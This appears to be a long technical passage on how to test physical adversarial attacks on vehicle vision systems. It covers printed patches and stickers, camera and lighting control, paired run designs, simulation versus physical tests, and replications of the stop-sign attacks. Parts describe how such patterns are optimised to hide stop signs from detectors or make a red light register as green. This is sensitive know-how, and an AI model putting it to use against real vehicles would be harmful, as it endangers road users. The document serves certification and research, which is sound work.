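Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how far printed patches depart from their digital originals. They used a ZED2i stereo camera, an iPhone 16 and a YI dash camera, and printed three patches on heavy paper with an industrial printer. In a second experiment, they photographed a scene in a controlled laboratory four times at 30-second intervals and compared each picture with the one before. Differences are on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

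| Camera | Printed v. digital: pixels that differ | Printed v. digital: largest difference | Repeat capture: pixels that differ | Repeat capture: largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i | 99.4–99.5% | 207–221 | 89.2–89.7% | 45–87 |
| iPhone 16 | 99.1–99.3% | 197–236 | 68.3–79.2% | 33–78 |
| YI dash camera | 99.4–99.5% | 231–242 | 71.4–71.9% | 88–125 |

On average, 99.34 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, which the study presents as evidence of inconsistent printing. This figure includes every pixel that changed, whether by 1 level or by 200. If each colour channel has random noise with a standard deviation of one level, two photographs of the same scene will differ in about 72 per cent of values in any one channel. If the noise is independent across the three channels, about 98 per cent of pixels will differ in at least one. Nobody could see this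 difference, and it would probably not affect a detector. Even in the repeat captures of an unchanged scene, 78 per cent of pixels changed on average.

The largest difference is no better as a summary, because a slight shift of the print can change one pixel at a black-and-white edge by more than 200 levels. The study also gives the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which averaged 8,264 for the repeat captures. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives a typical difference per value, which would be 3.3 levels for a full-HD colour frame and 18.6 for a crop of 256 by 256 pixels. Without the picture size, readers therefore can't tell whether the distance reflects ordinary noise or a visible change.

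A laboratory should align the two pictures and then report the median and 95th percentile of the differences, or the ΔE00 for each main colour. It should also report these measures for repeat captures of an unchanged scene, as a baseline.

The detector's response is more informative than the pixel counts. Across two detectors and five objects, the average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so the printed patches had lost most of their effect. But with a detection threshold of 0.5, even the digital patches hid the object in only 2 of the 10 cases, so the printed patches could not do much worse by that measure. For the potted plant, both detectors were slightly more confident with the printed patch than with none.

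Biton and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to optimise the pattern in the physical world to be sure of success. They did this with a projector, which displayed each new version on the object while a camera recorded the result. This method accounts for the real lens, ISP and lighting, although their experiments do not rule out that a better digital simulation would also work. It also ties the pattern to that camera and surface, which makes it hard for a second laboratory to reuse.

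### How the recapture procedure changed a benchmark

Recapture means photographing a printed or displayed image instead of the original scene. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the recapture procedure itself matters. Their study covers image classification without attacks, but it uses the same kinds of prints, cameras and lamps as a typical patch test.

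Yuan's team started from ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a published set of photographs of 1,000 images printed on PVC banners. Its creators had used it to show that Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the classifier is most confident, beats a camera's automatic exposure. The dataset's description gave the page size, print resolution and camera resolution, but not each image's size on the page, so the team had to infer this from the sizes of the published crops.

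They printed 20 of the images on vinyl and photographed them in a dark room with one Sony camera, fixed 21 centimetres from the board. At each of five light levels they took 3 pictures with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings. They repeated this for four combinations of print size and zoom, and averaged the accuracy of 12 classifier configurations:

| Procedure | Typical crop width | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single fixed exposure |
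|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print, 28 mm zoom | 310 pixels | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| Small print, 70 mm zoom | 840 pixels | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| Large print, 28 mm zoom | 1,920 pixels | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,180 pixels | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| Published benchmark, same 20 images | 280 pixels | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% |

Enlarging the print from about 2 centimetres wide to 13 raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, with the same images, lamp and camera. Zooming in on the small print raised accuracy by only 7 points, although the resulting 840 pixels are plenty for most classifiers. The small print itself probably lacked the detail, because it had only one printer dot per image pixel and a printer needs several dots to mix most colours.

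When a laboratory tests a half-size sign at half the distance, the sign covers the same number of camera pixels as a full-size sign at the full distance, but each element of its pattern has half as many printer dots across it.

On the published benchmark, the new method, Lens, was 21 points more accurate than the baseline, automatic exposure. In all four new procedures, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The first procedure was meant to resemble the original, and it roughly replicated the result for Lens, whose accuracy was within 4 points of the published figure. It did not replicate the result for automatic exposure, whose accuracy was 25 points higher than published.

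Yuan and colleagues offer four possible reasons but cannot choose between them: print quality, lighting, the camera, and the area the camera uses to measure brightness. The last would explain why the published automatic exposures look dark. Suppose a white board that reflects 80 per cent of the light fills nine tenths of the frame, and a target that reflects 20 per cent fills the rest. A camera that sets its exposure by the average of the whole frame will make the target 3.7 times darker than one that measures the target alone.

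The same mechanism can distort net attack success. If the control artefact is paler than the attack artefact, automatic exposure darkens the rest of the sign in the control test but not in the attack test. The two artefacts should match in average luminance as well as in size and material.

The team also photographed four physical scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lights. Automatic exposure scored 62.5 per cent and Lens 51.4 per cent. Each classifier had only 12 cases, so the gap is little more than one case per classifier, but the published advantage again did not appear.

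### The camera as product and the camera as instrument

In a certification test, the product under test includes the vehicle's production camera, with its ISP and automatic settings, and the windscreen. If the camera's processing happens to defeat a sticker, that should count in the vehicle's favour. A laboratory that photographs the sign with its own camera and feeds the pictures to the vehicle's model is testing a different product, as Phan and colleagues' results for one classifier behind four ISPs show. For the same reason, a software update that retunes the ISP can invalidate an earlier result even if the model has not changed.

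A reference camera is a measuring instrument, like the spectrophotometer and the luminance meter. Its images show whether the artefact looks the same today as it did last month or in another laboratory, and they are the input to the fixed reference model that checks each new batch of prints. The camera's automatic functions would hide changes in the artefact's appearance.

The usual standard for this kind of camera is EMVA 1288, from the European Machine Vision Association. Its version for cameras with a linear response is used to measure the noise in darkness, the system gain and the quantum efficiency (the share of arriving photons that the sensor converts into charge). A reference camera that outputs raw data should meet that version's conditions.

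The other version, EMVA (2021), treats the camera as a black box and allows internal noise reduction and sharpening. The operator shines even light on the sensor at 50 or more exposure levels, takes two pictures at each, and plots the output against the number of photons. The signal-to-noise ratio of the light itself is then

SNR(input) = (μ_p / σ_y) · |dμ_y / dμ_p|

where μ_p is the mean number of photons, μ_y the mean output and σ_y its noise. For a camera that raises brightness to the power 0.45, as many picture formats roughly do, this is 0.45 times the ratio measured on the output. An apparent 40 is really 18, so output figures from cameras with different tone curves are not comparable.

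Even this version requires a known exposure time, identical settings throughout, and noise that is independent between frames. A production camera that adjusts its exposure or averages successive frames breaks these conditions unless the manufacturer provides a way to turn those functions off. The standard measurement also uses uniform light and no lens, so it does not measure how sharply the camera records a pattern.

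IEEE 2020, published in March 2025, applies more directly to the production camera. It defines image quality tests for automotive cameras, whether a driver or a computer uses the picture. The software company Imatest, which helped write the standard, lists seven indicators in *IEEE 2020-2024 standard*: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (how much contrast survives in fine detail), flicker and contrast performance. The list omits colour, although the IEEE Standards Association includes it in the description of a current project under the same number. Until a standard covers colour, the laboratory should photograph a measured colour chart under each test light. These indicators do not predict an attack's success rate, but they can help explain why two vehicles with similar models respond differently to the same sticker.

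The two roles call for nearly opposite settings:

| Setting | Reference camera | Production camera |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and position | Lock focus, zoom and aperture; log the pixels across the sign at each distance | Leave as fitted; clean the windscreen; log height and calibration status |
| Exposure time and gain | Lock for each light level, with no ink clipped | Leave automatic; log the values if the vehicle provides them |
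| High dynamic range | Switch off, or lock the set of exposures | Leave automatic; log the mode if available |
| White balance | Lock the channel gains, set on a grey card | Leave automatic |
| Noise reduction, sharpening, tone curve | Switch off | Leave as shipped |
| File format | Raw | Log the format, and whether the model received the same frames |
| Software | Lock the version | Log the version; repeat the test after any change to the camera or ISP |

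Automatic exposure and white balance depend on what the camera saw in the preceding seconds, so every drive should start from the same place, with the same background, and give the camera time to settle before the sign comes into view. The laboratory should also repeat the clean drive several times before mounting any artefact, to measure how much the vehicle's output varies on its own.

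## Designing a controlled test

Specifications for the print, light and camera do not cover where the sign stands, which artefact the operator tests first or how the laboratory detects drift in its equipment, so two laboratories can meet every specification and still get different results. The limits suggested below are starting points, which a laboratory should revise once it has measured its own variation.

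### Fixtures

A fixture has to hold the sign still and let the operator change artefacts without changing the sign's position. One practical design is a rigid frame with locating pins that accepts identical sign boards. One board carries the clean sign, one the control artefact and one the attack artefact, so the operator doesn't have to peel off and reapply vinyl during the test.

The frame and the lamps stand on the same turntable, so turning it has the same effect on the sign's appearance as moving the camera around the sign. If the lamps stood on the floor, each turn would also change how the light hits the sign, and turning a glossy surface by 1 degree turns its reflections by 2 degrees.

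A sign of width W seen at an angle θ looks W·cos θ wide, so a small angle error dθ, in radians, changes the apparent width by a fraction tan θ · dθ. An error of 1 degree hardly matters when the camera faces the sign, but it changes the width by 1.7 per cent at 45 degrees and 3 per cent at 60. A tolerance of 0.3 degrees keeps the change below 1 per cent at all these angles. The tolerance for distance should be about 0.5 per cent, or 2.5 centimetres at 5 metres. Stickers should be within 1 millimetre of their specified positions on the board, because a 3-millimetre error shifts them by a full pixel in the image at 5 metres with the previous section's example camera.

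### Pairs, controls and run order

At each position, the operator photographs the clean, control and attack boards within a few minutes, so that each attack result can be compared with clean and control results from almost the same conditions. Outdoors, ten minutes is a reasonable limit, since the sun moves about 2.5 degrees in that time.

Among the n sets in which the model recognised the clean sign, let b be the number in which only the attack artefact caused an error and c the number in which only the control did. Then

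net attack success = (b − c) / n

Sets in which both artefacts caused an error, or neither did, do not affect the difference between the artefacts' error counts. The report should still give all four counts, because they show how often both artefacts caused an error in the same set.

The test order should be random because conditions drift during a test. Suppose the laboratory tests every control in the morning and every attack in the afternoon, and the camera becomes noisier as it warms up. If the noise causes 5 extra misses per 100 pictures, the net rate rises by 5 points for a reason unrelated to the pattern. Before the test starts, software should draw a random order of positions and a random order of boards at each position. Saving the random seed lets others check that the operator followed the order. The laboratory repeats the whole set of positions several times, with a new order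 each time.

### Reference artefacts

A reference artefact is an attack print that the laboratory tests every day with its reference camera and a fixed model. A very strong attack is a poor choice for this print if the laboratory records only success or failure, because it could weaken considerably and still succeed every time. Recording the model's margin (the score for the wrong label minus the score for the right one) avoids this problem.

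Suppose the margin averages 0.30 over the first 20 days, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The laboratory could investigate any reading outside 0.22–0.38 and stop testing at any reading outside 0.18–0.42. It should keep a second copy of the print in the dark and test it once a month. If the readings for both copies shift, the equipment has probably changed. If only the readings for the daily copy shift, that copy has probably faded.

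ISO 19206, the standard for the dummy cars, pedestrians and cyclists used to test active safety systems, offers a model for specifying physical adversarial artefacts. It specifies the properties of each target that sensors can measure, including size, visible colours, infrared reflectance and radar reflection, and how to measure them, so different manufacturers can build equivalent targets.

An attack artefact needs the same kind of physical specification as a dummy pedestrian. Matching measurements do not guarantee a matching attack, for the same reasons that limit colour tolerances, so the specification should also include the exact digital file and a permitted range for the margin on a named camera and model. Unlike a dummy, which represents pedestrians in general, an attack pattern exploits particular models and may stop fooling vehicles as those models change. A reference artefact can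 still be useful for checking equipment long after it no longer fools any current vehicle.

### Choosing a set-up

| Set-up | What it holds constant | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Printed artefact indoors | Print, light, position and background | Daylight brightness, long distances, vehicle motion |
| Artefact on a test track | Print and complete vehicle | Control of sun and cloud, an exactly repeated path |
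| Patch on a screen | Position, size and angle of every patch | Ink, surface finish and response to room light |
| Images fed to real hardware | Picture sequence and recognition unit | Depth and natural brightness; also lens and sensor if the images enter electronically |
| Scale model | Layout and light, at low cost | Fine print detail, headlamp geometry, vehicle dynamics |
| Simulation | Every setting | Printing, real sensors and anything the simulator omits |

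A track is the only one of these settings where the complete vehicle can be tested under realistic conditions, but the results can be hard to repeat. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches under traffic lights to make a red light register as green. They drove an automated research vehicle whose software combined two camera streams with a map and earlier frames. Under a bright, clear sky, the patches only slightly lowered the software's confidence. Under cloud, they sometimes changed the label it gave the light, and the vehicle drove on at a red light.

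The paper doesn't report the number of drives or the success rate for either sky condition. It states that the distance varied between 1 and 7 metres, yet seems to place the most reliable label changes beyond 7 metres, so another laboratory would not know at what distance to expect success. The sky may affect the results because a traffic light emits light while a patch only reflects it, so their relative brightness changes with the weather. Paired drives with a control patch and a luminance reading would help test this explanation.

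Testing with scale models avoids the weather, but some quantities do not scale with the model. At one tenth of the distance, the same headlamp puts 100 times as much light on the sign. The angle between lamp, sign and camera stays correct only if the lamp and camera are also ten times closer together. The glass beads in retroreflective sheeting remain full size. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects a driving simulator to two small laboratory vehicles, LIMO and JetBot, and to production cars. The short paper reports no success rates or repeatability figures, so it cannot show whether a result on a small vehicle predicts one on a car. For now, scale models are best used to rehearse a procedure.

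### Patches on screens

Bagley and colleagues designed their screen protocol to remove differences in printing, mounting and pose from comparisons between patches. It has six steps:

1. Stand a life-size cardboard figure in a laboratory with controlled lighting, with a flat screen where the person would wear the patch.
2. Show each patch in turn without moving the screen, so that position, size and angle stay the same.
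3. Show a black screen and a random-noise patch as controls.
4. Film the scene and run a number of frames for each patch through the person detector.
5. Take the highest detection score in each frame and average these scores for each patch.
6. Repeat at distances from 2 to 9 metres, at angles up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, and with six different figures.

The team's new patches usually lowered the score more than an established patch did. But even with the patch's position fixed, the scores jumped sharply between some neighbouring distances, and the team called the attacks' performance erratic. A laboratory therefore cannot safely estimate the result at 6 metres from those at 5 and 7.

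A certification test should report the share of frames below a stated threshold as well as the average score, because an average of 0.5 could mean that every frame scored 0.5, or that half scored 0.9 and half 0.1. The team also tested the patches physically on detectors other than the one they were made for, but left out the results because the attacks transferred too poorly. A certification body would need those results most, since it will rarely have patches made for the exact model in the vehicle.

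A screen emits its own light, so the laboratory has to match its brightness to the room lighting. To imitate paper at 500 lux, the laboratory can set the screen's white to 127 candelas per square metre, the luminance of the white ink in the earlier example. It has to reset the screen whenever the room light changes. Many liquid-crystal screens also look dimmer and change colour when viewed from the side, so the operator should measure luminance from every camera position.

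Bagley and colleagues left the non-printability score out of their optimisation because they did not intend to print the patches for this test, so the patches may contain colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A laboratory should print the best few patches and test them at the same positions before relying on a ranking from a screen test.

The white ink in the earlier daylight example is roughly 21 times as bright as a screen at 300 candelas per square metre. A camera facing the screen needs a longer exposure or more amplification, which adds blur or noise that the daylight picture would not have.

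A screen with a 60-hertz refresh rate replaces its picture every 16.7 milliseconds. This hardly matters for a still patch if the backlight is steady, but a pulsing backlight can cause the same dark bands as a flickering lamp. In a simulated approach at 30 miles an hour, the car advances 22 centimetres between pictures, so a sign 10 metres away grows in steps of about 2 per cent. A short exposure may also record the screen halfway through a change. The operator should film a plain grey screen and a moving test pattern at the shortest exposure the camera will use, and look for bands and torn edges.

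The published protocol does not specify the screen's brightness or refresh rate, so a second laboratory could follow all six steps and still show the camera a different picture.

### Real hardware in front of a screen

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle component receives simulated inputs. Jendrny describes one in *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen zur Evaluation der IT-Sicherheit von visuellen Fahrassistenzsystemen*, a bachelor's thesis supervised with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Jendrny placed a commercial sign-recognition unit in front of a screen. A signal generator sent the unit signals indicating that the car was moving, and a computer read the unit's output from the CAN bus, the network that connects a vehicle's electronic units. A webcam at the same distance from the screen supplied pictures to five neural networks.

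Jendrny first showed 72 photographs of real speed-limit signs, placed in street scenes. Across five trials with three screens, each network read between 69 and 72 of them correctly. In two trials that differed only in the screen, the five networks made a total of 7 errors with one screen and 6 with the other. This shows that clean signs are easy to read on either screen, but it is weak evidence about attacks, where a small change in colour can decide the result.

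He then tested ten attack designs on every sign, each covering 1 to 5 per cent of the pixels. This produced 3,600 pictures for each of the six systems, or 21,600 tests in total, far more than anyone could run with printed stickers. If the commercial unit reported nothing within two seconds, he counted an error, because the unit could have either missed the sign or not known it.

Twelve of the attacks that changed 1 per cent of the pixels fooled all six systems. Seven of these used signs that at least one system misread without an attack, and two of the other five were identical, which left four distinct attacks. Jendrny recreated these four on real signs, using 13 black and white stickers for each. The altered signs caused errors in 19 of the 24 combinations of sign and system. One network read all four signs correctly, and the commercial unit reported none of them.

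The attacks succeeded 24 times on screen and 19 times on real signs, which suggests that the method finds usable attacks. But Jendrny chose these four attacks because they worked on every system, so their success rate could hardly rise on real signs, and the stickers only approximated the pixel patterns. The unit recognised an unaltered sign each time, so it was working. Testing a sign with 13 stickers in other places would have shown whether the pattern mattered.

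The screen is also much closer than a real sign, so a camera focused for the road may capture it slightly blurred. A laboratory can avoid this by feeding images into the unit electronically, but then it no longer tests the lens or sensor.

### Can simulation replace outdoor tests?

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *PADetBench* that attacks should be compared in a simulator, where the tester can repeat the weather, sun and camera position exactly. A fair comparison between two attacks needs the same viewing angle, light and shadows, because each can change a network's output. Outdoors, the sun moves and nobody can return a camera to exactly the same place, so each attack faces slightly different conditions. Losses in printing and photography add variation the tester cannot control.

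The study used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 attacks on 48 detectors, in more than 8,000 evaluations. It tested each attack in the same scenes as a clean object and an object with random noise. Attack success is defined as 1 − M(attack)/M(clean), where M is a detection measure such as average recall. If recall is 0.90 on clean objects, 0.80 with noise and 0.40 with the attack, the success rate is 56 per cent for the attack and 11 per cent for the noise. Subtracting the noise result leaves a net effect of about 44 percentage points.

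A fair comparison does not require identical conditions, which are impossible outdoors because no two pictures are the same. Testing the artefacts in random order prevents the differences in conditions from consistently favouring one of them, and repeated runs show how much those differences affect the results. A simulation removes this variation, but it can be wrong by the same amount every time, and repeating it will not reveal the error.

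Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, show how large such an error could be. They took 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs and worked out, for each one, how a patch on its surface would tilt, shrink and change in brightness. To choose the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch and compared the real patch with the digital one. They also built a simple synthetic test, which pasted one drawing of each sign onto street backgrounds. These are the attack success rates in the synthetic and the realistic test:

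| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The synthetic test overstated every success rate, and no fixed correction would bring its results into line with the realistic test. With the smallest patch, YOLOF appeared 15 percentage points more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in the synthetic test, but the two were equally vulnerable in the realistic one. Rates for individual types of sign also showed no clear relationship between the tests. Lighting had the largest effect. Without the brightness adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

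The table compares different patches, because the team optimised one set on synthetic signs and the other on real photographs. Another result helps to separate the effect of the patches from that of the test images. Against a version of Faster R-CNN trained to resist attacks, small patches optimised on synthetic signs succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time on synthetic signs and 2.7 per cent on real photographs.

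The REAP patches are still digital. They looked similar to real patches in the 44 pairs, but REAP does not report whether a detector made the same errors on both. REAP therefore shows that a simple simulation can give very different results from a better one. It does not test CARLA, which models light and geometry in far more detail than pasted drawings do.

*AdvScene* (2026) makes the missing comparison with printed patches. The method builds a three-dimensional model of a real place from ordinary photographs, attaches the patch to a surface in the model and renders it from any viewpoint. To check it, the team printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 pictures of each object on average. They then rendered every view from the same camera position, and also tried a simple overlay that tilted the flat patch and pasted it onto the picture. Some of the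 success rates were:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All pictures | All angles | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The team reports 99.3 per cent consistency with the physical tests, but this figure compares only overall rates, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated success by 15 to 17 points and did worse than the simple overlay. Vehicles make most decisions about road signs at those distances. The team acknowledges the problem and bases its main conclusions on closer views. The method also leaves out changes in lighting, print faults and surface reflections.

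On this evidence, a laboratory should use simulation to choose what to test physically. AdvScene renders 2,457 views of a scene, which is enough to find the distances and angles where an attack starts or stops working. The laboratory can then test its printed artefact on both sides of those limits. It should base the pass or fail decision on the physical results.

### A worked test record

This example uses invented results for a 75-centimetre stop sign and one set of stickers designed to hide it from a detector. The laboratory tests a production camera and its detector indoors and can read the detector's output.

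| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Share of single frames in which the detector misses the sign with the attack, among those in which it finds the clean sign |
| Detection rule | Confidence of at least 0.50; shared area at least half of the combined area of the predicted and true boxes |
| Artefacts | Clean board C1; control board K1 (unoptimised stickers, same size and material); attack board A1; file hash and print batch on file |
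| Print check | Median ΔE00 from master 0.9, largest 2.1 |
| Light | 2,000 lux; nine points within 4% of the mean; drift 1.1% |
| Camera | Serial number, software version and automatic settings logged; three seconds to settle before each frame |
| Positions | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m; 0, 15 and 30 degrees |
| Largest position errors | Distance 0.3%; angle 0.2 degrees |
| Order | Ten rounds of 12 positions, random seed 4127 |
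| Reference margin | 0.31 at the start, 0.29 midway, 0.30 at the end; limits 0.18–0.42 |
| Sets attempted | 120, with three frames each |
| Clean sign found | 114; all six misses at 20 m and 30 degrees |
| Missed with attack only / control only / both / neither | 35 / 3 / 6 / 70 |
| Attack rate | 41 of 114, or 36.0% |
| Control rate | 9 of 114, or 7.9% |
| Net attack success | 28.1 percentage points |
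| Attack misses by distance | 2 of 30 at 5 m; 6 of 30 at 10 m; 13 of 30 at 15 m; 20 of 24 at 20 m |
| Deviations | Round 6 interrupted when a door let in daylight; affected set repeated, both versions kept |

The laboratory records results for each distance separately and stores every original frame, so that others can recalculate the rate for different positions or thresholds without repeating the test. It should write the rule for repeating interrupted sets before testing begins. Otherwise an operator could find a reason to repeat only the sets with unwelcome results.

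### An interlaboratory trial

In a first trial, eight laboratories could share one travelling kit containing a reference camera and six boards: a clean sign, a control, a weak attack, two copies of a medium attack, and a strong attack. The organiser gives the boards code numbers and does not tell the laboratories that two are copies. If the copies give different results in every laboratory, that would suggest a difference between the prints, whereas a discrepancy in only one laboratory would suggest a problem with its procedure.

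Each laboratory tests every board five times at each of the 12 positions in the worked record, then repeats the session on another day in a new random order. One session produces 360 frames, and the whole trial produces 5,760. The laboratories use their own lamps, fixtures and operators, so differences between their results come mainly from these.

Every laboratory calculates its own rates and sends its original frames to the organiser, who runs them all through one copy of the model. If the laboratories' rates differ but the organiser's results for their frames match, the laboratories are counting differently. If the organiser's results also differ, the frames differ, and the light and position records may show why.

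Prints can fade or get damaged in transit, so the kit returns to the organiser after every two laboratories for a colour measurement and a reference test. Each laboratory has the kit for two weeks and each check, including one at the start, takes a week, so the trial takes about five months. If a board drifts outside its tolerance, the organiser marks all results since its last good check as doubtful.

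Two further rounds can reintroduce sources of variation that the kit removes. In one, the laboratories test the same boards with their own cameras. In the other, they receive only the digital files and print the artefacts themselves. The organiser should publish every laboratory's results from all rounds, including outliers, and exclude a result only for a documented fault. Removing a laboratory because its results differ from the others would make the method look more reproducible than it is.

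## What happened when published attacks were tried again

A team that retries a published attack may be testing whether it can regenerate the pattern from the paper or the code, whether a print of the pattern still works on the same model in another place and with other equipment, or whether the print works on a different system. The third is the certification test itself, and a laboratory cannot interpret a vehicle's result until it has confirmed the first two. Published retests often test one of these things and draw conclusions about another.

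### The stop-sign dispute

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) is an early version of the stop-sign sticker study that the team published in final form in 2018. The team also tested a poster that looked like a faded stop sign. In the drive-by test, LISA-CNN classified the poster as a Speed Limit 45 sign in all 37 sampled frames. A second network, trained mainly on German signs, classified the sign with abstract-art stickers as the attacker intended in 28 of 32 frames.

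*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov and colleagues' own pictures and videos of altered stop signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Both did worse when the sign looked small, and YOLO got worse sooner than Faster R-CNN. When Evtimov and colleagues then supplied full-resolution videos, YOLO did better and Faster R-CNN found even distant signs. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

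The prints, light and camera were the same as before, so the difference must come from the model and how its input was cropped. The classifier only had to identify a sign that filled the image, whereas the detectors first had to find the sign in an image of the whole street.

Lu and colleagues argued that cropping had made the attack look more robust than it was. The original team cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so a sign 12 metres away reached the classifier at the same size as one 1.5 metres away. At 12 metres, the camera in the earlier examples would record a 75-centimetre sign about 100 pixels wide, three times the width the classifier could use. The stationary tests therefore provide little evidence about the effect of distance. The argument is weaker for the drive-by test, which started about 76 metres away, where the sign would be only 16 pixels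 wide. The stickers still succeeded in most of the frames sampled from that test.

A detector's box is also rarely exact, and scoring rules commonly accept an overlap of one half. For a box of the right size that has slipped sideways by a distance s on a sign of width w, the overlap (shared area over combined area) is

(w − s) / (w + s)

which stays at or above one half until s exceeds w/3. In a 32-pixel picture, the pattern could therefore sit more than 10 pixels from where the attacker expected it. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts would disrupt the pattern. The crop test in the 2018 paper partly supports them, because a less exact crop lowered the success rate on both networks. But most of the effect survived, so shifted boxes alone probably do not explain why the detectors were unaffected.

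A simpler possible explanation is that Evtimov and colleagues had computed their patterns for two small classifiers, and nobody had computed one for YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A pattern often fails on a network it was not made for, whether or not that network has to locate objects itself. The October test could not separate this explanation from one based on the structure of detectors. Lu and colleagues did have some reason to blame that structure, since their own earlier attempts to fool a detector had failed.

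### The reply

The original team replied in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that detectors are harder to fool and presented new stickers made for YOLO v2. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they considered too late for a car to brake safely. The note gave no success rates.

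Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, supplied the method and the counts. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. So at each round of the optimisation they placed the sign at a random position and rotation. They also began to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, because heavily pixelated patterns lost their effect at a distance. Finally, they replaced the classifier's error measure with

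J = max over s, b of P(s, b, stop sign)

where s is one of the 361 grid cells into which YOLO v2 divides the picture, b is one of five boxes per cell, and P is the probability that the box contains a stop sign. Reducing the maximum forces down all 1,805 probabilities, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one answer.

The team filmed a poster and a pair of rectangular stickers, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and stopping when the sign had left the picture. They counted the frames in which the detector missed it:

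| Place | Poster, YOLO v2 | Stickers, YOLO v2 | Poster, Faster R-CNN | Stickers, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The patterns' success rates were 13 to 22 percentage points lower outdoors than indoors on the detector they were made for, and 40 to 46 points lower on the other. A pattern that barely works on a detector it wasn't made for can easily fail when the light is worse or the camera moves.

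A second laboratory would find it hard to match the counts. At 30 frames a second, each cell of the table represents about eight seconds of film, so it may describe a single approach to the sign. The team says it ran the same videos through both detectors, but the total frame counts differ, by 19 for the outdoor stickers. The detection threshold for Faster R-CNN was 0.80. For YOLO, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and cites the default of 0.25 in another.

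The same paper includes an early attempt at the opposite attack, with stickers that make YOLO detect stop signs on a wall or a cupboard. The stickers worked in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues found this attack especially sensitive to the size of the stickers, their surroundings and the movement of the camera. Even the researchers who designed an attack may therefore get very different success rates from one recording to the next.

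*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, repeated that Faster R-CNN reliably detects the original signs, but it also presented a physical attack that hides a sign from detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) did the same to Faster R-CNN with patterns that a person would probably notice. Lu and colleagues had been right that the 2017 signs did not fool standard detectors. They had also doubted whether any printed pattern could, but an attack that did so appeared about two months later.

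### Remaking the classifier attack

The original result on classifiers has held up better, but only on the original kind of classifier. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, remade the attack in a similar form. They trained three network designs on American signs (the LISA dataset) and again on German signs (GTSRB), and computed new patterns for each of the six resulting models. One kind of pattern resembled dirt or graffiti and the other was openly visible. They printed each altered stop sign, pinned it to a white wall and moved a camera towards it. These are the shares of trials in which the model gave the attacker's label:

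| Network design | Trained on | Inconspicuous pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German signs | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American signs | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German signs | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | American signs | 0% | 0% |
| CNN-STN | German signs | 0% | 100% |

The first row is close to a replication of the 2017 poster result, with a new team, a retrained network and a new print. The second row uses the same network design, but the rate for the inconspicuous pattern falls to almost zero. "The same model" in a test protocol therefore has to mean the same trained weights, because a laboratory that trains the same design on other pictures has a different target.

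Success in a digital test did not guarantee that an attack on CNN-STN would work in print. The CNN-STN model trained on American signs gave the digital version of the visible pattern the intended label with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the printed version never worked. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the changes were too faint to survive printing, although they say this doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. They also write that three of the four CNN-STN signs worked in the physical test, but their results list only one.

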